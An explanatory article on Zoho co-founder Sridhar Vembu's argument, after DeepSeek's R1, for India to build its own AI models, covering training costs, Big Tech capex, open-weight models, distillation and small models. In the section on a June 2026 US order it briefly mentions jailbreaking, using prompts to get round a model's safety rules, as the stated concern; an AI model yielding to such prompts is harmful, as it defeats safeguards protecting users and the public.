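# Sridhar Vembu's case for Indian AI models after DeepSeek

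## Who is Sridhar Vembu, and why did DeepSeek matter in India?

Sridhar Vembu is an Indian engineer and businessman who co-founded Zoho, a business software company based in Chennai, and is its chief scientist. He argues that India must develop its own technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), because foreign suppliers can withdraw theirs. He gained a new example in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company less than two years old, released an AI model that rivalled the best American ones and that anyone could download. Many Indians asked why their country had no comparable model, and ten days after the release the Indian government was inviting companies to build one.

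### Zoho

Vembu studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, took a doctorate at Princeton and worked for the American chip company Qualcomm. He did not enjoy academic life and later burnt his thesis, according to *The Contrarian* (2022), Founding Fuel's profile of him. In 1996 he started AdventNet, which later became Zoho, with his brothers Kumar and Sekar and three others, Tony Thomas, Srinivas Kanumuru and Shailesh Kumar Davey.

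AdventNet sold software for managing computer networks, mostly to the makers of network equipment. In 1999, at the height of the dotcom boom, another technology company offered $25 million for AdventNet, which had fewer than 100 employees and little revenue. Vembu asked his co-founders whether they would regret refusing if the company were dead in five years, and they said they would not. The crash that followed wiped out most of its customers. AdventNet survived because it had spent little during the boom and because its Japanese customers kept buying.

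Vembu was chief executive by 2000, and between 2002 and 2004 most of the other founders left to start their own firms. He and Davey then took the company into two new businesses. ManageEngine makes software for corporate IT departments. Zoho.com provides online software for email, documents, accounting and customer records, the last of which competes with the American company Salesforce. By 2022 a customer could run an entire business on Zoho's forty-odd products, and the company's revenue for the 2021 financial year was $677 million.

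Zoho grew without outside investors. Vembu told Founding Fuel that venture capitalists "tend to impose premature ambition on entrepreneurs and demand premature execution". Zoho put its profits into research and its own equipment, including servers, which most software firms rent from Amazon or Microsoft. Kanchwala reported in October 2026, in *Zoho Says It Built Its Own Cloud From Scratch*, that the company also wrote its own databases, search and storage systems. In 2022, Vembu said Zoho owned its servers more to save money than for sovereignty. He said listed software companies spend 20 to 22% of their revenue on rented computing, which a firm that lives on its own profits cannot afford for long.

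Zoho is also unusual for putting offices in villages and smaller cities. Vembu came back from California in 2019 and settled in Mathalamparai, a village in Tenkasi district about 650 kilometres from Chennai. Zoho has a large office in the district, and during the pandemic it rented houses and halls in villages and turned them into small offices for engineers. The smallest, with five or six people, were hard to sustain once staff began returning to the big centres, so the company started linking them to hubs in smaller cities such as Madurai. In an interview that Constellation Research quoted, Vembu said he wanted to "create good jobs, in smaller communities". Zoho also trains school-leavers, at first mostly from poor families, as programmers. It pays them a stipend while they learn and then hires them. The programme began with five students, and by 2022 more than 13,000 people were applying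 for 125 places.

Two of Vembu's brothers appear in the same news coverage and are easy to confuse with him. Mani Vembu, the youngest, joined the company as an engineer in 1998, became chief operating officer and now runs the Zoho.com division. Kumar Vembu co-founded the company, left in the early 2000s and founded GoFrugal, which makes software for shops. His name still appears alongside Zoho's in headlines, but his opinions on AI differ from Sridhar's.

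AI is raising costs at Zoho, where Vembu is chief scientist. Prokerala's *Zoho freezes pay hikes as AI-driven costs rise dramatically* reported an October 2026 post in which Vembu wrote that the company would not give its usual pay rise that year. He said server prices had risen fourfold, staff were using more and more AI, and the workforce had not grown for 18 months.

### Models, chips and weights

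The argument in India is about who should build foundation models. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the school of data science and AI at IIT Madras, defines them as models "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind ChatGPT, is a foundation model that learns mainly from text. Its maker trains it once, at great expense. It can then draft letters, answer a farmer's question or write software, with some adjustment for each use. A country that doesn't build foundation models can still have a large AI industry, but that industry will depend on models made in other countries.

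A model's parameters are a very long list of numbers, which are close to random when training starts. The computer uses them to predict what comes next in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and so of the cost of training and running it. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters, according to TestingCatalog's *Open-source DeepSeek R1 challenges OpenAI's o1 in advanced benchmarks*, but uses only 37 billion at any one moment. This makes it much cheaper to run than its full size suggests.

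All this arithmetic calls for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does them more or less in turn. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the GPU market. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful GPUs to China, which is one reason a strong Chinese model came as a surprise.

DeepSeek also published its model's parameters, known as weights, whereas OpenAI keeps those of its leading models on its own machines, where customers send their questions. Anyone with enough GPUs can download an open-weight model like DeepSeek's, run it without the maker's knowledge, and keep running it if relations with the maker's country turn bad. DeepSeek and the press usually call the model "open source", which slightly overstates its openness. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry lists the training data as undocumented,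 apart from DeepSeek's statement that the base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Chinese and English. An Indian company can use and modify the model, but it cannot retrace from the beginning how DeepSeek made it.

### January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek (2025) reported that it performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, on mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks. The licence allowed anyone to sell products built on R1 and to train other models on its answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek used distillation to make six smaller models, which it released with R1. Two of them, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's smaller o1-mini.

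The stock market took a week to react. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing close to $600 billion in market value. It was the largest one-day loss for any company in American history and more than twice the previous record. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* attributed the sell-off to fears of competition from DeepSeek, which had said that an earlier model, released in December, cost less than $6 million to build. Investors reasoned that if a good model needed so few chips, American companies might soon buy fewer of them. Analysts at the brokerage Cantor expected the opposite, that progress in AI would increase the industry's demand for computing power. Over the preceding weekend, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

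That same Monday, Vembu wrote on X that he would step down as chief executive and become chief scientist because of what the company now faced, "including recent major developments in AI". In the post, which Rediff's *Zoho Corp CEO Steps Down to Focus on R&D* quotes at length, he said he wanted to give all his time to research, along with his rural development work, and was happy to be doing "hands-on technical work" again. Davey took over as group chief executive.

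Vembu did not name DeepSeek, and there is no good evidence that R1 caused the move. A week is a short time to reorganise a company's leadership, and the change also gave new responsibilities to the heads of three divisions. His interest in AI also predated R1. In September 2024 he described Zoho's work on small models for specific tasks, such as summarising documents or predicting which customers would leave, and said the company meant to build LLMs as well. Inc42's *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Steps Down From CEO Role To Focus On R&D* mentioned that interview when it reported the change. He was still chief scientist in late October 2026, when IANS's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now* (2026) quoted him on how AI would affect the price of software work.

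### "Why not India?"

DeepSeek's success mattered in India because the country has millions of software workers and supplies a large share of the world's AI talent, yet had produced no LLM of comparable standing. The usual explanation was a lack of money, and some experts had advised India against spending billions of dollars on a rival to OpenAI's models. Sukumaran (2025) wrote in *India's DeepSeek for Its Own AI* that the Chinese startup weakened the case for that advice by claiming to have built such a rival for a fraction of the sum. It had also done so under American chip restrictions. According to a commentary from George Mason University, Indian political and business leaders began to speak of AI as a question of national autonomy, amid worries that a country dependent on American and Chinese models would become a "digital colony".

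Other explanations for India's lag in AI were less flattering than a lack of money. According to the BBC's *India seeks AI breakthrough*, India received less than half a percent of the world's AI patents between 2010 and 2022, and many of its best researchers leave. Its big IT companies had grown by selling inexpensive services to foreign clients and had never turned to building foundational AI of their own. DeepSeek had published a cheaper training method, but that would not by itself give India the researchers it needed.

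The government responded on 30 January, when Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, invited startups and researchers to propose Indian foundation models. The models could be large or small but had to be trained on Indian data, and the state would support the winners with grants, computing credits or investment. *India set to launch its AI model in next 10 months* (Singh, 2025) reported from the press conference that Vaishnaw expected an Indian LLM within ten months. The official account, the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), reported that he hoped for a model within six months and that several more teams were aiming for eight to ten.

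The Diplomat's *India's AI Awakening* (2025) says the announcement settled a debate in Indian policy and business circles about whether the country should build such a model at all. The announcement came quickly, but the hardware behind it was not a response to DeepSeek. The ministry had approached suppliers of computing power in August 2024, five months before R1, under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that dates from March of that year. It opened their price bids on 22 January 2025. DeepSeek seems to have changed how the government intended to use the chips and how urgently ministers spoke about that use.

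Vaishnaw emphasized the number of chips, saying India had secured 18,693 GPUs, while DeepSeek had trained its model on about 2,000 and ChatGPT had needed 25,000. The comparison overstates India's position because DeepSeek's figure covers one company training one model, while India's covers a pool owned by ten suppliers and meant to be shared by universities, startups, small businesses and public agencies. Only about 10,000 of India's chips were available at the time. More practically, Vaishnaw proposed hosting DeepSeek's own model on Indian servers after security checks so that local developers could use it, which was possible because the model's weights were open.

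Prasanto Roy, a technology analyst, told the BBC that the ten-month timetable was a knee-jerk reaction to DeepSeek, and doubted that India could produce anything like it for at least a few years.

The other sign of a changed mood came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At an event in India in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who had once run Google's Indian business, asked him whether India could build something like ChatGPT. "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models," Altman replied. Indians remembered the line as an insult, and the head of the IT company Tech Mahindra publicly accepted the "challenge". But Altman had also said that "it's your job to like try anyway" and that he believed both things. *'Taken out of context'* (Dixit, 2023) reports that he later said the question had been about a team with $10 million.

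On 5 February 2025, sixteen days after R1's release, Altman sat beside Vaishnaw in New Delhi and said that India "should be one of the leaders of the AI revolution". Mathrubhumi (2025) reported the remark and Vaishnaw's reply that India had reached the Moon for a fraction of what others paid and should be able to do the same with an AI model.

Altman had changed his position less than the headlines suggested. He still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier, with models among the most capable in the world. But in remarks quoted in Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks, says low-cost LLMs are now doable*, he said the industry had since learned a great deal about small models from distillation, and that training a reasoning model was "still expensive" but "doable". He wanted India to lead in small models, as the title of Business Today's *India should be a leader in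 building small AI models* (2025) shows. He also had a commercial reason to be gracious, because India had become OpenAI's second-largest market and its users there had tripled in a year.

Kumar Vembu disputes that India missed anything. He told The Federal, in *Why India should stop worrying about building an AI foundational model*, that a country with little capital could not have paid for the early research, when nobody knew whether it would work. Now that others have proved the science, he said, building a model is mostly an engineering problem and costs less to attempt. He grants that this lets latecomers compete. Even so, he would put education and the use of AI in ordinary businesses first, since Indian companies have always been better at applications than at the technology beneath them. He said India neglected operating systems, programming languages and processors for forty years,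 and people started asking why it had no GPUs or large models only when AI arrived.

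## What did Vembu conclude from DeepSeek, and has it held up?

Sridhar Vembu was more eager than his brother to see India build a rival to DeepSeek's models. When Indians asked in late January 2025 why India could not do what China had done, he replied that "India can, and it is not that hard". Business Today's *'Why can't India do what China did...'* (2025) reported the remark two days after he stepped down as chief executive. It also reported his observation that Chinese entrepreneurs had never had it easy either, and quoted a student at a leading Indian institute who thought that "the ship has long sailed".

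Vembu turned the remark into an economic argument in February, at Zoho's yearly event for industry analysts in Austin, Texas. His keynote divided the recent history of AI into two eras, BC ("Big Capex") and AD ("After DeepSeek"). In the first, the largest technology companies had dominated AI through capital expenditure (capex), spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Vembu put the industry's spending so far at over $250 billion and Microsoft's at $90 billion, and mentioned 60 Chinese labs working on AI. He inferred that India, too, could innovate without more money.

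Jon Arnold, an independent analyst who was in the audience, reported in *ZohoDay25* (2025) Vembu's argument that such heavy spending kept newcomers out, and that investors would lose their appetite for AI if the returns did not justify it. Vembu expected DeepSeek to "demolish" the old high-spending model, while Arnold thought it was too early to tell. The theory suited Zoho, which could never have matched Microsoft's budget.

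His $250 billion figure was reasonable. Fortune (2026) put the combined capex of the four biggest data-centre operators at just over $200 billion in 2024 alone, although that covers everything they built, not only AI. The weak point in his comparison was his figure for the cost of DeepSeek's model.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous sum comes from DeepSeek's (2024) technical report on V3, the model on which it later built R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, GPUs that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on that many chips. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or a little under two months. DeepSeek then trained the model briefly to handle longer documents, and even more briefly to follow instructions and reason better. It priced all of this at $2 per GPU-hour.

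| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Handling longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Following instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is an estimate, but a believable one. V3 sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, known as experts, so only 37 billion of its parameters are active at a time. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each training token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. If all the parameters were active every time, that number would be 18 times larger. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar calculation with a slightly smaller training set and got 2.5 million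 GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. It concluded that V3 follows the known relationship between a model's size, its data and its cost.

DeepSeek said the sum covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In these experiments, researchers remove or change one part of a model and retrain it to see how much that part mattered. Because the calculation counts only GPU-hours, it also omits salaries, data collection and cleaning, and the cost of running the finished model for users. The sum also excludes the training of an early R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

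These omitted costs can easily exceed the cost of the final run. Suppose a lab tests 100 ideas, each in a training run one-fiftieth the size of the final one. The tests use twice as much computing as the final run and raise the total from $5.6 million to nearly $17 million, yet the lab could still truthfully report that its final run cost $5.6 million. Or suppose it rents 2,048 GPUs for a year because it does not know in advance which ideas will work. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $36 million. DeepSeek has not published what it spent on research, so nobody can say how close either example comes.

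Comparing $5.6 million with $250 billion is also misleading because Big Tech's capex pays for buildings and machines that train many models and answer customers' questions for years. A fairer comparison is with another single training run. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips and performed no better than V3. At $2 an hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million. DeepSeek spent roughly an eleventh of that, an impressive saving, but Vembu's two figures differ by a factor of about 45,000.

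DeepSeek was also not short of money. Its parent, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the American bans on advanced chips. India's labs cannot buy all the chips they want either. Vembu complained in October 2025 that Indian buyers of GPUs faced a quota.

Part of his inference still holds. DeepSeek published its methods, so a later lab can skip many of the experiments whose cost the $5.6 million figure left out. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists several models built with modest amounts of computing. Apertus, a public Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, took about six million GPU-hours, which would cost $12 million at DeepSeek's hourly price. The Chinese company MiniMax started from a model it already had and spent three weeks and about $530,000 on reinforcement learning, in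 which a model tries problems and receives a reward for good answers. A well-run Indian lab could afford either project, but neither sum would be enough to keep it at the frontier year after year.

### Big Capex after DeepSeek

The largest American companies did not cut their spending. In April 2026 Fortune reported that capital spending by the same four operators was on course to approach $700 billion that year, more than three times the 2024 figure. By the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed over $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

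The $3 trillion is not directly comparable with Vembu's $250 billion because it measures promised spending, not money already spent. It includes $1.3 trillion of future leases, some for 30 years, and some orders unrelated to data centres. But yearly capex has also risen, and the keynote was wrong on this point. Nearly two years into the "After DeepSeek" era, Big Capex was larger than ever. It is still unclear whether the spending is sustainable. It has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

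The keynote also implied that labs with less money could keep up, and that claim has held up better. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, combined four benchmarks into one score and gave V3 94.1 points against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Open-weight models have stayed fairly close. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match a closed model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

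Other tests show a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Models may do better on public tests partly because developers prepare for them. In the same data, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, so Vembu gave his keynote when cheap models looked unusually strong.

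The open-weight models that keep up are also getting bigger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), about four times as many as V3. Three days after unveiling the model, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because the company had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A company that wants to sell a large model must pay for the machines that run it, however little the training cost. For that reason, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as mainly economic, with revenue paying for the next round of investment.

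### Did the Chinese labs copy?

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial scale" distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese labs have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

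Moonshot credits K3's progress to its own changes to the model's architecture. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, defends that account by pointing to when K3.1 Pro was released. American companies had tightened their defences against distillation, Chinese labs released little of note for two months, and many observers concluded that the labs had depended on copying. Then in late October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a difficult programming benchmark.

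This evidence counts against the claim that distillation explains everything, but it does not show how much distillation contributed. Moonshot might have collected outputs from American models before the defences improved, and a lab can invent a better architecture and still train on another company's answers. The arithmetic for V3 makes the reported cost credible but does not show where the training data came from. Describing distillation as "one factor among several" fits what is publicly known better than the official American view, which rests on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

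The answer matters for Vembu's argument because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. If DeepSeek kept its model cheap mainly through distillation, then cheap models exist only because somebody else paid for expensive ones, and a country that relies on the technique will always be behind. It would also depend on foreign companies that can block its access, which is the weakness Vembu wants India to escape. If the savings came mainly from better engineering, Indian researchers could study the published methods and improve on them without anyone's permission.

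### From "not that hard" to $100 billion

In February 2026 Vembu himself called the contest to build the largest models a "$50 billion, 100 billion game". Telecom Live's *Avoid costly, large LLM buildouts; focus on smaller models* reported his advice that India should look for approaches that need less energy and capital instead of competing with those models head-on. In June, after an American order had led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, he raised the estimate. *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.'s Call for Sovereign AI* (Bhushan, 2026) quotes his post, which put the cost at "of the order of $100+ billion to even get in the game". He added that India could not get all the GPUs even with the money, and that he did not want the government to pay.

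Vembu did not explain how he reached $100 billion, but it is a plausible price for a frontier lab's equipment. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, estimated that filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion, according to heise's *IBM CEO Considers Current AI Frenzy Unsustainable*. At that price, Vembu's sum would equip one such site and part of another, while the largest companies are planning many.

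A defender of Vembu could argue that the new figures, which look like a reversal of the keynote, concern a different question. In Austin he spoke about innovating with little money, whereas in 2026 he was estimating the cost of competing to build the world's most capable models. He still believed in cheaper research. Business Today's *'Ultimate weapon...'* (2026) reported that Zoho was pursuing less expensive methods of its own, and quoted him as saying "We are patient. I am confident we will get there." NDTV's *'We Tap Talent At Its Source'* recorded that he had also said at an NDTV awards ceremony that DeepSeek "showed that you can do it a lot cheaper" and that Zoho was "working on disrupting that way".

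That defence supports the keynote's advice to India, but not the forecast that DeepSeek would demolish Big Capex. It works less well for the January remark, "Not that hard", which was about whether India could do what China had done. China had produced a model that rivalled OpenAI's best, so the remark is difficult to reconcile with the view that India cannot afford to compete.

Vembu may also have overcorrected. Moonshot got within about three months of the frontier even though, as She Zongming notes, Chinese labs have less money and computing power than their American rivals. With a budget well above the $5.6 million of a training run but well below the $100 billion of a race, a country could build strong models that trail the best by some months. Vembu has not publicly estimated what that would cost.

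### The bubble and the five-year test

Vembu thinks much of Big Tech's spending on AI is a mistake. In October 2025 interviews collected by TelecomTalk, he argued that investments on such a scale should already have produced dramatic gains in office work, and that the gains so far were too small. In programming, for example, he said AI wrote routine code well, partly because poor programming languages require so much of it, but it assisted good programmers without replacing them. He also complained of "round-tripping", in which one company funds another and the money comes back as revenue. By May 2026 he was calling AI "the biggest bubble yet", in a post reported by Business Today's *'AI is the biggest investment bubble yet'* (2026).

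Vembu does not think AI is a fraud. He points out that fibre-optic cables and online shopping also went through financial bubbles and remained useful after the crash. The comparison is flawed because a buried cable can carry traffic for decades, whereas Krishna expects companies to replace their AI hardware after five years. A crash would leave later users with cheaper data centres, but the chips would be going out of date.

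The productivity argument has held up less well. Coding models have improved greatly since October 2025, and a year later Zoho's own use of AI had grown so much that it was part of the reason its staff got no pay rise. This is real demand, even if it proves too small to repay trillions of dollars.

*Zoho's Sridhar Vembu warns against chasing AI investment bubble* (Rajan, 2026) gives 22 June 2026 as the date on which Vembu cited Krishna as saying that the data-centre build-out was a bubble. Krishna had earlier been more careful. Techzine's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna* reported him as saying that AI was not a bubble, although the spending on data centres would be hard to sustain. Vembu wrote that Zoho would instead invest in preparing data, in reinforcement learning and in compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, so that it could verify what AI produces. DT Next quoted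 him as calling this "normal prudence" and telling anyone who found it defeatist that "we will talk in 5 years".

That sets the date at June 2031, but Vembu did not say what would count as winning. A crash in AI shares would support his view of the investment but would not show that Zoho's cheaper research had worked. Zoho could succeed with its own methods even if Big Tech earned back its investment. By then, if Krishna is right about the hardware, companies will have replaced most of the chips they were installing when Vembu wrote, and their accounts should show whether those chips earned back their cost.

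## Why does Vembu want Indian technology, and what should India build?

Vembu wants India to make its own technology even where foreign products are better or cheaper, because a foreign seller can stop selling. He made this argument in an interview with the news site Moneycontrol in October 2025, eight months before the American government gave him his best example.

Vembu observed that technology has become pervasive over the last 25 years, so whoever controls it has power over everyone who relies on it. Governments use that power as a weapon. According to TelecomTalk, Vembu complained that countries selling technology to India also "dictate terms on what you can and cannot do". A government can do this without cutting anyone off, because the customer knows that it could. India has little to threaten them with in return. Vembu partly blamed economists trained at places like Columbia, Chicago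 and Harvard, who he said had told the country to focus on services and import everything else.

GPUs were his main example, because of the quota he said Indian buyers faced. It is unclear which quota he meant. The Biden administration had planned to cap GPU exports to India and many other countries, but the Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025.

Vembu thinks India should build some technologies and buy others. "What we don't build we should be able to buy," he said, and he asked for "more symmetry in the technologies we trade", so that each side needs something from the other. India would share what it owned, as it has done with UPI, its instant-payment system. Zoho already trades this way. When the interviewers asked about its heavy reliance on North American customers, Vembu said it sold to them "very happily", just as Indians buy Apple computers. However, an American company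 that took his argument seriously might hesitate to buy from Zoho.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, which were only days old. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that Washington was worried about jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get round a model's safety rules. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that rival models had them too. Because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, the company disabled both models for all customers. Its other Claude models kept working.

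Vembu wrote the next day that "everyone outside America" had lost access. He concluded that "technology is the ultimate weapon" and that globalisation was dead. Anthropic's statement, which NDTV (2026) quoted alongside his post, showed that Americans had lost access too.

Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The interruption had lasted 19 days. The order still confirmed Vembu's main warning, since a government had cut off paying customers overnight over something they had not done. But a company could have used an older Claude model or a competitor's in the meantime, so the episode is better evidence for keeping a fallback than for owning a frontier model. Customers also had no say in when the suspension ended, so they can't count on another one being as short.

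His point about bargaining is harder to support. Britain, a close American ally with a strong AI research base, asked for an exemption and did not get one. China has far better AI labs than India or Britain, yet the United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips. Domestic capability has helped Chinese companies cope with the restrictions but has not ended them.

### Small models

Vembu's immediate advice in June was to use smaller models, which he had praised for months. Storyboard18's *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu champions Swadeshi tech* (2025) reports that in the October interview he called small models, including those that run on a phone or other device, India's "sweet spot", because they cost less and avoid the heavy power and water demands of large data centres. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said India's small models were "unglamorous right now, but they get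 the job done". He expected the country to scale up as costs fell, according to Asianet Newsable's *India investing in smaller, cost-effective AI models, says Zoho's Vembu* (2026).

Small models have no agreed size limit. *Why AI is thinking small* (2026), an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, defines them as models with fewer than 40 billion parameters. In October, Vembu described two models under that limit that Zoho was working on, one with 7 billion parameters and another with 70 million.

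Model size matters to Vembu's argument because it determines how many restricted chips a company needs. Each parameter normally takes two bytes of memory. A model with 70 million parameters therefore needs 0.14 gigabytes, which fits easily on a phone, and one with 7 billion needs 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single GPU. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was the top open-weight model when it came out, has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. It needs about 1,500 gigabytes, or 19 of Nvidia's H100 chips, just to hold the parameters. Engineers can compress all of these models, but their relative sizes stay much the same. A GPU quota that made GLM-5.2 impossible to run might hardly affect a company using a 7-billion-parameter model.

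Small models work best when the user supplies the facts. Summarising a customer's complaint requires understanding and rephrasing it, but little knowledge of the world. Sridhar's brother Mani told Forbes India that Zoho learned from hosting other people's models that one with 3 or 7 billion parameters could summarise emails and support tickets well if Zoho optimised it for the job. Ramprakash Ramamoorthy, the head of Zoho Labs, told Frost & Sullivan (2026) that when Zoho tested AI on its internal legal help desk, a chatbot alone did not achieve much. The gains came after engineers connected the AI to records of who was available, what the customer had asked before and who was allowed to see what.

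The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of large language models, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she argues that engineers should build specific tools for specific contexts, and that pursuing one huge model for everything produces poor tools and strengthens a few large companies. She wants local organisations, such as those working on languages with little digital text, to train smaller models and pool their resources. Her argument relies on a principle of good engineering and needs test results to support it.

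Some of the most useful evidence comes from organisations that run models but do not sell them. Purdue University in Indiana hosts open models for its researchers. In August 2026, Purdue RCAC's *Hosted Models* recommended Qwen 3.6, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, for programming and for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It recommended an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters for general reasoning. Purdue was choosing only among the models on its own machines, so its advice does not show how far either model is from the frontier.

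An Indian example has more mixed results. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* describes an open model with 26.3 billion parameters, of which about 3.6 billion are active at a time, and compares it with seven others of similar size. EKA-1 scored highest on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, with 95.1. It scored lowest on a test of following instructions, with 72.6, while the best model scored 94.5. On MILU, a test in Indian languages, it scored 49.9 and the best model scored 72.6, although Soket designed EKA-1 for Indian languages. These are the developer's own figures, and the comparison leaves out frontier models.

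Running a capable model on a phone or laptop may soon be realistic. Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B* describes a model with 8.4 billion parameters that the company says is very good at mathematics and programming and small enough to run on a device. But a small model has less room to store facts than a large one, so even if it is good at mathematics, it is more likely to fail on an obscure question unless someone gives it a document to consult.

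### The pyramid beneath AI

Vembu thinks India's dependence goes well beyond AI models. In June 2026 he compared AI to the tip of a pyramid, with semiconductors, precision components, industrial software and specialised hardware beneath it. India does not make most of these. Kanchwala's *India Must Focus On Building Entire Technology Stack, Not Just AI Models* reports that Vembu was responding to a post by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about the businesses that grow up around AI.

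Vembu's model here is Japan, where he said companies "we don't hear about" own technologies that AI data centres need. Ajinomoto, for example, is best known for food seasoning, but it also makes the insulating film inside the packages of most high-end processors. Such a product requires chemists and engineers who spend years improving a material and its manufacture, and then more years persuading cautious chip companies to rely on it, but it does not require a $100 billion data centre. A rich newcomer could buy the same equipment and still lack the experience. Vembu said most of these capabilities "require time and talent, and far smaller amounts of money than AI itself".

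The word "most" matters in that sentence because the pyramid also includes making advanced chips, and a single leading-edge factory costs more than $10 billion. India could become very good at films, valves or design software and still have to import every GPU.

The plan makes more sense as a way to gain the symmetry Vembu wants. If American data centres needed an Indian component, Washington would have a reason to keep India supplied with chips. Japan's experience in June suggests this leverage may be limited. The order covered all foreign nationals, so Japanese customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 regardless of what Japanese companies supplied to American data centres.

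Zoho shelved its own semiconductor plan. In October 2025, Vembu told Moneycontrol that he would not return to it "in the near term". He said the company would concentrate on AI and its messaging app, Arattai, for at least six months and did not have the "bandwidth" for chips. Zoho was short of staff time, which fits his view that talent matters more than money in these industries. Even a profitable company with more than 18,000 employees and no outside investors to rush it found that talent hard to spare.

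### Chinese models on Indian servers

The smaller models Vembu recommended in June included Indian models and Chinese open-weight models, according to Business Today. "With a bit of effort, we can make them work," he wrote. He also asked why Indians should pay companies that did not want to sell to them.

This advice is consistent with Vembu's worry about foreign suppliers, even though India's relations with China are worse than its relations with the United States. Nobody in China can take back a model whose weights are already on an Indian server. That makes it different from TikTok and the dozens of other Chinese apps that India banned after a deadly border clash in 2020, because an app's owner can change it or switch it off.

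Downloading a Chinese model protects an Indian company's access only to that version. Beijing could tell its labs to stop publishing weights, or the labs could keep them private to earn more. The company would then be left with its old model while competitors moved on to better ones, and at the present pace of AI a model is out of date within a year or so. A Chinese model also reflects its developer's choices. It may repeat Beijing's position on subjects such as the disputed border, and engineers who retrain it can correct only the biases they notice.

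An American embargo on GPUs would affect India gradually, because the chips already in Indian data centres would keep working. Companies would be unable to add capacity and would struggle to replace chips as they wore out. Small models would help them make the existing supply last longer.

| How an Indian company gets its model | Example | What it keeps if the supplier cuts it off | What it loses |
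|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a foreign model online | Fable 5 | Nothing | Access, at once |
| Runs foreign weights on its own servers | Qwen at Zoho | The current version | Future versions |
| Retrains a foreign open-weight model | Sarvam-M | Its own adapted version | Better models to start from |
| Trains a model from scratch on imported GPUs | Zia LLM | The model and the skill to make another | New GPUs |

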